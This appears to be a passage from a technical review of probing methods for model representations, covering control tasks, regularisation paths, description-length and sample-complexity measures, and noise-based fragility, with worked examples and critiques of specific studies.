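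The question tokens are a stricter comparison than the random letters. Probes on the answer state score 14.7 points higher than probes on the question tokens in the baseline model, but only 2.7 points higher in the version whose latent training target was dropped midway. Much of what the probe reads at the answer state can therefore already be read at the question tokens. Like Pimentel and colleagues' control functions, this comparison replaces the representation rather than the labels, and it works even though no question recurs.

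### Shuffled progress in robot control

π0.5 is a robot-control model that produces movements from camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how much of a task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They used 5,000 simulated demonstrations of ten tasks, such as putting a fruit on a plate.

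They compared a linear probe with neural networks that had one hidden layer of 32 to 1,024 units. They trained each on the real values and again, with the same settings, after shuffling the values across all moments of all demonstrations. The gap between the results on real and shuffled values remained large even for the widest networks, and they take this as evidence that progress is a meaningful property of the layer.

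Any probe that works will show a large gap on held-out demonstrations. Progress falls evenly from 1 to 0, so the best prediction for a shuffled value is always 0.5, with an average error of 0.25. A wider network cannot improve on this. It also cannot appear much worse, because the procedure keeps the lowest validation error from 300 epochs, and an early epoch will usually be close to 0.25. Memorising the shuffled values would lower the error only on the training data, which the procedure also records. A low training error would therefore show that the network has the capacity to memorise them.

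Another test revealed a weakness that the shuffled values could not. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "apple", and left the images unchanged. The linear probe on the first layer of the language model had an R² of 0.95 on ordinary demonstrations, where 1 means perfect prediction. Its output hardly changed when the instruction did, so it was probably tracking the usual sequence of movements regardless of the goal. The robot's behavior mostly stayed the same too, and in all ten trials with fruit, it still reached for the original one.

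They also replaced the representation by training a linear probe directly on the raw observations. On new demonstrations of one task, the probe on the model's activations had an average error of 0.103, compared with 11.97 for the probe on raw observations. They conclude that progress is not linearly recoverable from the observations. But progress is on a scale from 0 to 1, so always predicting 0.5 would give an error of about 0.25, and a strong L2 penalty would have pushed the probe towards a constant prediction. The error of 11.97 shows that the fit broke down on new data, not how well a properly regularised probe on the observations could do.

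Shuffling across all moments also makes the control harder than the real task, because neighbouring moments look alike and have nearly the same real value but unrelated shuffled values. A better control could divide each demonstration into eight equal periods and give each of the ten tasks its own random order of eight progress values. The third period of "select fruit" would then have the same value in every demonstration, including the held-out ones, so a probe could predict it by recognising the task and the period. If a probe predicted real progress much more accurately than these scrambled values, this would suggest that the layer arranges moments in order of progress and doesn't just make each period recognisable.

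### What could recur in a picture?

A control task for images needs an equivalent of the word. Object class can't serve as one in the standard ImageNet probe, because the class is already the label. Randomly exchanging the names of the 1,000 classes would leave the classification problem unchanged, so the control probe would be as accurate as the real one and selectivity would be zero.

Assigning control labels by class is more useful when the real task is coarser than the classes. Suppose a probe must decide whether a photograph shows an animal. A control could divide the 1,000 classes at random into two groups with the same sizes as "animal" and "not an animal". A probe can solve the control task on new photographs by identifying the class and applying the group it learned for that class, just as Hewitt and Liang's probes identify a word and apply the tag they learned for it. If the real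 grouping is much easier to learn than random ones, the encoder places animals together. If it isn't, the probe may only be memorising a list of classes.

For probes that read one small image patch at a time, a researcher could group similar patches from different images into clusters, often called visual words, and give each cluster a random label. The result would depend on how the patches were clustered. Clusters based on the activations being probed would be easy to separate by construction, while clusters based on raw pixels might mostly reflect brightness and colour.

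An untrained network is the easiest control to use on both vision and language models because it provides a baseline without random labels. Alain and Bengio used one for images, and Hewitt and Liang used one for text. But it doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise from a trained model, as the results for prompting GPT-2 showed.

The case for using the same informative control on both kinds of model therefore rests on analogy. None of the studies described here runs a control with recurring labels on both an image encoder and a language model, so none directly shows that such a control would work equally well on both.

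### Recurring words in newer language models

Hewitt and Liang's original control tasks carry over fairly easily to newer language models. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* applies them to the 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter Pythia models at 19 stages of training. For each of seven tasks, including parts of speech and types of named entity, it gives every word a random label, drawn with the same frequencies as the real labels. The training and test texts share words, so a control probe can do well by memorising each word's label.

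A linear probe may be able to memorise more in current studies than it could with ELMo, where word types far outnumbered dimensions. Datasets of true and false statements often cover only a few hundred cities or people, so a truth probe with 4,096 weights may be able to memorise every one of them. We can't use Hewitt and Liang's control accuracies to predict how such a probe will perform.

In five of the Pythia study's tasks, a linear probe predicts how common a token or short sequence of tokens is, for example the probability of a token given the one before it. The training and test sets for these tasks share no sequences, so the control probes have a negative R². R² is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the correct values.

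Let y be the random values and ŷ the probe's predictions. If they are unrelated and have the same average, the average squared error is Var(y) + Var(ŷ), and so

R² = 1 − [Var(y) + Var(ŷ)] / Var(y) = −Var(ŷ) / Var(y)

A control probe that always predicts the average has an R² of 0. If it fits the random training values more closely, its predictions on new sequences vary more and it scores lower. When the variance of its predictions is a fifth of the variance of the correct values, R² is −0.2. On the hardest of the five real tasks, the best layer of the larger model reaches 0.179, and subtracting −0.2 would give a selectivity of 0.379. The real probe therefore appears better the more the control probe memorises, which is the opposite of what a control task is for. Training for longer or with a weaker penalty could increase this distortion.

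With the strict split, the real probe can't benefit from memorising sequences either, so no control is needed for that. But the probe can still memorise single tokens, because every token in the test pairs also occurs in the training set. This could help it, since a pair's probability depends partly on how common its second token is. A control that gave each second token a random value, shared by all pairs ending in that token, would measure how much the probe could gain this way.

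As with older models, one control probe should use the same training recipe and penalty as the real probe, and a second should have its penalty tuned separately. With only a few hundred examples, the two control probes could differ considerably.

Step-by-step reasoning, which Mehrafarin and Konstas studied, raises a further problem, because a label may be more common at some positions in the text than at others. If most states near the end are labelled "correct", the real probe can score well there using position alone. The control probe can't do this if its labels are drawn in the same way at every position. Drawing the control labels with the real label frequencies at each position keeps the comparison fair.

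### A control for a truth probe

A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" may learn which cities usually appear in true statements. A researcher could measure this risk by assigning random labels to the cities. For example, the researcher could write six statements about each of 400 cities, on topics such as its country, continent and main language. Four statements about each city would go in the training set and two in the test set, so that every city appears in both. The researcher would then choose 200 cities at random and label every statement about them "true" and every statement about the other 200 "false", whether or not it is correct.

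The control probe should read the same layer and token as the real probe and use the same training recipe. About half the real statements should be true, both overall and within each topic, to match the control. If the proportion varied by topic, the real probe could raise its score by recognising the topic, which the control probe cannot do. The control is worth repeating with perhaps 20 different random assignments. It has only 400 independent labels, however many statements the dataset contains, so a probe that has memorised nothing could easily score 2 or 3 points above or below 50 per cent in a single run.

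A high control accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that memorising has inflated the real score. Let c be the control accuracy, and let q be the share of real test statements whose label matches the more common training label for their city. A probe that only memorises cities would then score about

cq + (1 − c)(1 − q)

on the real task. With c = 0.95 and q = 0.8, that is 77 per cent. With c = 0.95 and q = 0.5 it is 50 per cent, so memorising is no help at all, even though the probe is very good at it. The formula probably overestimates the danger when q is below 1, because conflicting labels for the same city make memorising harder. Simply subtracting c from the real accuracy, as selectivity does, would ignore q.

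The researcher can lower q to 0.5 by giving each city equal numbers of true and false statements, but must do so separately in the training and test sets. Suppose a city has three true and three false statements, and all three true ones and one false one end up in the training set. Both of its test statements are then false, so a probe that memorised "true" for this city gets both wrong.

The researcher should also test the real probe on cities that never appear in training. Together, the three accuracies suggest different explanations:

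| Real task, familiar cities | Real task, new cities | Control task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Near chance | The probe uses something that statements about different cities share, and it can't memorise cities well |
| High | High | High | The probe could memorise cities but doesn't need to |
| High | Near chance | High | The probe has mostly memorised which cities go with "true" |
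| High | Near chance | Near chance | Something else links the training and test statements, such as repeated wording |
| Near chance | Near chance | High | Training works, but the layer doesn't make truth linearly readable, or the probe needs more examples |
| Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | Training may have failed, so the researcher should refit with standardised inputs and a solver such as L-BFGS |

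The last two rows could help interpret low scores. If a probe on an early layer can't predict truth but learns random labels for 400 cities, the optimiser can fit something at that layer. A complete failure of training, like that of the hospital probe that gave every patient the same diagnosis, is then much less likely. Slow fitting is still possible, because the activations may vary a lot between cities and only a little between true and false statements, so the control probe could converge long before the real one.

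A truth probe can pass all these tests and still detect something other than truth. Likely statements are more often true than unlikely ones, so a probe that detects likelihood would do well on new cities without memorising anything. Random labels can't expose this, so the researcher needs test statements that are unlikely but true or likely but false, such as surprising facts and plausible errors. Changing the instruction served the same purpose for the robot probe, and negated sentences served it for the truth probes of Poulis and colleagues.

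## Which ways of probing depend less on training choices?

A linear probe depends least on training choices if the researcher standardises the activations, adds an explicit penalty and solves for the exact minimum. The optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the number of steps then no longer matter, but the strength of the penalty still does. Some researchers have proposed replacing accuracy with measures of how complex a probe has to be, or how many examples it needs. These measures can distinguish tasks and layers that accuracy can't, but each still depends on the chosen training procedure.

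### Solving for the minimum

In vision, normalising the activations closed most of the gaps between recipes. Standardisation also changes what a penalty does. In the earlier two-feature example, an L2 penalty of only 0.001 kept even a fully converged probe at 80 per cent accuracy, because the reliable feature x2 was so small. If x2 has unit variance instead, the penalised squared loss has its minimum at

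w1 = 0.6α/D and w2 = (0.64 + α)/D, with D = (1 + α)² − 0.36

The weight on x2 is now larger for every α, so the probe is always 100 per cent accurate. But information in the small difference between two nearly identical dimensions is still hard to use, because using it requires large weights, which a penalty suppresses.

A convex solver such as L-BFGS removes the choice of optimiser, learning rate, schedule, batch size and starting point, provided that it gets close enough to the minimum. One can check this without knowing where the minimum is. Let J(w) be the average cross-entropy loss plus (α/2)‖w‖², for a probe without a bias, and let w* be the exact solution. J curves upwards at least as steeply as the penalty alone, so

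‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇J(w)‖ / α

A standardised activation vector with 4,096 dimensions has a length of about 64. If α is 0.01 and the gradient's length is 10^(−6), the weights are within 0.0001 of the solution, and the probe's output on such a vector is within 0.0064 of the solution's output. If α is 0.00001, the same gradient length gives a bound of 6.4 on the output error, which is too loose to be much use. Researchers should report the tolerance together with the penalty, and use a smaller tolerance when the penalty is weaker.

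When α is chosen on validation data, the researcher no longer picks its value but still has to pick the range of penalties and the validation data. If the validation texts resemble the training texts, the chosen probe may work poorly on new kinds of text, as Bajwa and Poesio's results on deception suggest. Small validation sets also can't separate similar penalties, since the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 examples and 80 per cent accuracy. Accuracy doesn't help in choosing a direction either, because changing α can rotate the weight vector a long way without changing any predicted label.

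It is safer to report the probe's results along the whole penalty path, from a penalty so strong that the weights are nearly zero to one so weak that the probe fits the training data almost perfectly. If layer 20 beats layer 12 at every penalty strength, the strength of the penalty can't explain the difference. Early stopping acts much like an L2 penalty, so the path also gives a rough idea of what shorter training runs would have found. Computing the path takes little compute because the activations stay the same and each solution is a good starting point for the next. The path still depends on the type of penalty, and an L1 penalty would produce a different one.

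Researchers can also check whether two probes agree on individual examples. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) did this for probes on three language models after changing batch size and numerical precision, which slightly alters how the activations are rounded. For probes that read the prompt, accuracy moved by less than half a point and fewer than one verdict in a thousand changed. During generation, the rounding sometimes changed which words the model wrote, and nearly all the changed verdicts came from texts where this had happened. The share of verdicts that changed was two to nine times the change in accuracy. The same check would suit comparisons between training recipes, because two probes that are both 90 per cent accurate can disagree on as many as 20 per cent of the examples.

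### Counting the cost of the probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, she can send that label in −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1. The total over all the labels is the probe's cross-entropy loss in bits. Without a probe, she needs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels.

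Bob doesn't have the probe, however, so the code also has to include the cost of giving it to him. The variational code does this explicitly:

L_var = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[Σ log₂ p_w(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

P is a probability distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance. Alice chooses a second distribution, Q, to make the total number of bits as small as possible. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the number of bits for the weights, and the rest is the expected number of bits for the labels if Bob draws his weights from Q. Alice needs more bits for a weight that she has to specify precisely. For example, if P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q is a normal distribution with mean 1, the weight takes 3.3 bits when Q has a standard deviation of 0.1 but only 1.2 bits when it has a standard deviation of 0.5. A weight that makes no difference to the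 predictions takes no bits, because Q can equal P for that weight.

The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, using the same algorithm and random seed, and she uses the probe to encode the second block. They retrain on both blocks before she sends the third, and so on:

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1)

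Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and the sum runs over all the blocks except the last. The code is short if the probe learns to predict the labels well from few examples.

For example, take 400 statements that are true or false, sent in blocks of 100, 100 and 200. The probe gets 80 per cent of the second block right and 90 per cent of the third. In the table, the cautious probe gives the labels it picks a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.9 in the third, while the overconfident probe picks the same labels but always gives them 0.999:

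| Block | Labels sent | Labels the probe trained on | Accuracy | Bits, cautious probe | Bits, overconfident probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | none | none | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 80% | 72 | 199 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 90% | 94 | 200 |
| Total | 400 | | | 266 | 499 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 400 bits, so the overconfident probe is worse than none, even though it is as accurate as the cautious one. Long training without a penalty produces this overconfidence on separable data because the weights keep growing. Training length can therefore affect code length more than it affects accuracy. Voita and Titov largely avoid the problem in their standard probes by stopping training once the loss on development data no longer improves.

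They interpret the online code's excess over the final probe's loss as the number of bits needed to describe the probe. If a probe trained on all 400 statements needed 0.4 bits per label, 160 of the cautious probe's 266 bits would encode the labels and 106 would describe the probe. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this interpretation by proving that the excess is an upper bound on a code length for the weights. But that code length depends on which weights the learning algorithm tends to produce, so the same probe has a different code length under a different algorithm. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) likewise notes that the online code depends on the learning algorithm but has no explicit complexity penalty.

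### Ten probes on ELMo

Voita and Titov compared real part-of-speech tags with Hewitt and Liang's random tags on ELMo, including layer 0, whose vectors depend only on the word and not on its context. Their main probe was a neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths below are in kilobits:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real | Online code, random | Variational code, real | Variational code, random |
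|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the online code for the random tags is 1.7 times as long. The accuracy is higher because a vector that identifies the word is enough to predict its random tag, while the real tag sometimes depends on context that layer 0 lacks. The real tags have a shorter code because similar words tend to have the same real tag, so a probe can learn them from far fewer examples.

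They repeated this with ten probes that had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of the ten probes, but the code was shorter for the real tags for all ten. This is good evidence that code length distinguishes these two tasks more reliably than accuracy does.

This result is weaker evidence that code length itself is stable. At layer 0, accuracy on the real tags varied by only 0.2 points across the ten probes, while the online code ranged from 163 to 173 kilobits. The code for the random tags ranged from 275 to 438 kilobits. The order of the two tasks never changed because the gap between them is so large. Variation of this size might change the order where gaps are smaller, such as between neighbouring layers of a language model.

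Voita and Titov also used five random seeds. With one seed, layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 on the real tags (97.48 against 97.31), and with another it was less accurate (97.38 against 97.48), but layer 1 always had the shorter code. Layer 1 also has a much shorter code for the random tags, and layer 2 still has higher selectivity, so the shorter code for the real tags doesn't show which layer encodes grammar better.

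All these probes were nonlinear, and the ten settings differed only in size. Every probe used Adam with an initial learning rate of 0.001. Comparing the two codes comes closest to testing the learning-rate schedule, because the variational probes trained for 200 epochs at a constant rate, while the standard probes halved the rate during training and stopped early. The layers rank the same under both codes in the table above, but the test is imperfect because the loss function also changes. The codes disagree in at least one other case, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. There, ELMo's second layer has a longer variational code than the same layer with random weights (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), but a shorter online code (55 against 65).

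*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the online code because ordinary probe results depend so much on hyperparameters. That choice assumes the code stays stable on newer models and under other optimisers, which Voita and Titov's experiments didn't test. To use it with a linear probe, a researcher could fix the learning algorithm by standardising the activations and solving a penalised problem for each block, with α chosen by cross-validation on the labels sent so far. Bob, the receiver, has those labels too, so he could do the same. The blocks also need adjusting for small datasets, because Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1 per cent of the data, which would be half an example in a training set of 490.

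### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that a description length depends on the prior over weights, and that a researcher can choose a prior to favour almost any probe. They prefer to measure accuracy and complexity separately and plot one against the other. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The curve through these probes is the Pareto frontier, and the area under it, called the hypervolume, summarises how well probes do on a representation at all levels of complexity.

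For linear probes, one of their measures of complexity is the nuclear norm of the weight matrix, which is the sum of its singular values. They trained 50 probes for each task and representation to minimise

−Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖*

with λ from about 0.001 to 8, as well as λ = 0. This amounts to a published penalty path, though for a different penalty from the usual L2. A frontier also protects against an occasional failed run, because a badly trained probe drops out as soon as another probe is simpler and more accurate. It doesn't help if the same optimiser stops too early on all 50.

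The nuclear norm of W depends on the scale of the activations, which is a weakness when comparing representations. If all the activations double, W can halve and give the same predictions, so the probe looks half as complex. Standardising the activations mostly fixes this. Pimentel and colleagues compared representations with one-hot vectors, which only identify each word. But they trained those vectors together with the probe, so part of what the probe learned may not have counted towards the norm of W.

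Their other measure also works for nonlinear probes. They shuffle the labels of individual words, train the probe on them, and record its accuracy on the training set. This measures how much the probe can memorise, whereas accuracy on new data stays at chance for shuffled labels. The result depends on training length, because a probe usually memorises more when trained for longer.

On part-of-speech labelling, one-hot vectors and fastText's context-free vectors beat BERT at every level of the nuclear norm in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the task is too easy to reveal what BERT encodes. Looking up each word's usual tag gets 72 to 87 per cent right, depending on the language. On full dependency parsing, where the probe must predict the structure of a whole sentence, BERT's hypervolume in English is 0.57 and fastText's is 0.40. BERT also scores higher in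 Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but slightly lower in Marathi, at 0.25 against 0.27.

*What are They Thinking?* (2026) also plots probe accuracy against probe size, using the newer models Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and includes controls with random labels and random embeddings. But size is only part of a probe's complexity. Two linear probes with 4,096 weights each can memorise very different amounts if one has a strong regularisation penalty and the other has none.

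### How much data does the probe need?

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, showed that the ranking of representations by either accuracy or description length can change with dataset size. They plot a probe's loss on new data against the number of training examples. An ordinary probe result is one point on this curve, and the online code length is roughly the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset.

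They computed such curves for part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, using the same kind of probe as Voita and Titov. The losses and codes are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits):

| Measure | Dataset size | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 461 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Online code | 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Validation loss | 474,838 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Online code | 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

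With 461 examples, the code is shortest for layer 0, which has no access to context, and with 474,838 it is shortest for layer 1. Many probing datasets for large language models have only a few hundred examples, and at that size a short code may only mean that a layer makes a rough rule easy to learn.

Whitney and colleagues propose that researchers instead decide what loss ε would count as solving the task. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples with which the probe reaches that loss. Surplus description length adds up only the loss above ε:

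SDL = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

where L(n) is the expected loss after training on n examples. In the earlier example with 400 statements, the cautious probe's losses are 1, 0.72 and 0.47 bits per label. With ε = 0.5, its surplus is 50 bits from the first block, 22 from the second and nothing from the third, or 72 bits in total. Further data adds nothing as long as the loss stays below 0.5.

With ε = 0.1 nats, layer 1 of ELMo needs about 238,000 examples and layer 2 needs about 475,000. The true ratio may not be two, because the curve was estimated at a limited number of dataset sizes. Layer 0 doesn't reach the target even with all the data, and with 461 examples no layer does. In those cases the method gives only a lower bound on the number of examples needed, so the researcher knows the dataset is too small to draw a conclusion.

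These measures depend on ε instead of dataset size. They also rely on the loss falling as the training set grows, which can fail to happen for weakly penalised linear probes when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that all the measures depend on the probing algorithm, including its hyperparameters. An undertrained probe may never reach ε, however good the representation is.

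Some researchers suggest combining several probing algorithms, and two studies develop this idea. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) computes an online code from several kinds of probe and can switch between them as the data accumulate, so a simple probe can encode the early labels and a more complex one the later labels. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) searches a family of probes and hyperparameters for the combination with the highest Bayesian evidence, which is the probability the probe assigns to the labels, averaged over its prior on the weights. It found that different representations did best with different probes, and warns that results from a single configuration may mislead. Both approaches depend less on any single probe, but researchers must still choose which probes to include.

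### Adding noise once accuracy stops changing

Accuracy is uninformative when every layer or model scores close to 100 per cent. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, found this problem in OLMo-2 1B, a language model whose developers published many versions saved during training. By training step 4,000, linear probes distinguished sentences like "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman" with about 95 per cent accuracy, averaged over 16 layers, and they hardly improved up to step 36,000.

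The proposed measure, fragility, is based on how much random noise a trained probe can withstand. Reblitz-Richardson adds Gaussian noise to the test activations and raises its standard deviation σ from 0.1 to 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and in some experiments up to 100. The critical noise is the first σ at which the probe's accuracy falls below 60 per cent. A low critical noise means the representation is fragile.

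For a linear probe, one can calculate the effect exactly. Let mᵢ be the distance of example i from the decision boundary, with a negative sign if the probe labels it wrongly. Then

accuracy with noise σ = average of Φ(mᵢ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The distances depend on the probe's direction, so the critical noise does too. Three of the perfectly accurate probes from the earlier example with truth and topic show how much this can matter:

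| Method | Direction | Exact critical noise | Value on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 3.9 | 10 |
| Maximum margin | (1, −1) | 2.8 | 3 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | (1, −4) | 1.0 | 1 |

The exact values differ fourfold and the coarse-grid values differ tenfold, although the representation is the same. Fragility therefore depends on both the representation and how the probe was trained.

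On OLMo-2, the average critical noise rose to about 18 by step 4,000 and then fell to 4.7 by step 36,000, while accuracy stayed flat. Late layers also withstood 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones. But Reblitz-Richardson found that activations are about eight times larger in late layers, so the same noise disturbs them much less. With every layer's activations rescaled to the same average size and the probes retrained, the average critical noise was nearly constant (13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000), and late layers withstood only about twice as much noise as early ones. Most of the measured change in fragility therefore came from changes in the size of the activations.

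The best remaining evidence for the measure comes from fine-tuning one version of the model on three collections of text: moral stories, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and general text without a moral theme. Probe accuracy ended at 74 to 75 per cent in all three. The model trained on repeated statements had the lowest critical noise, at 1.37 after correction for activation size, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between this model and the one trained on stories is 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

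Reblitz-Richardson trained all the probes with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01 for 50 epochs, without weight decay or early stopping, and didn't test other recipes. With a fixed number of Adam steps, rescaling the activations to correct for their size also changes how far each probe gets in training, so part of the difference between the raw and corrected results may come from the fit. The paper describes this correction as equivalent to rescaling the noise, which would be true if each layer's activations fully determined its probe. Solving for each probe at several penalties and calculating the critical noise from the formula would separate the effect of the fit from that of rescaling the noise, and would avoid the coarse grid.
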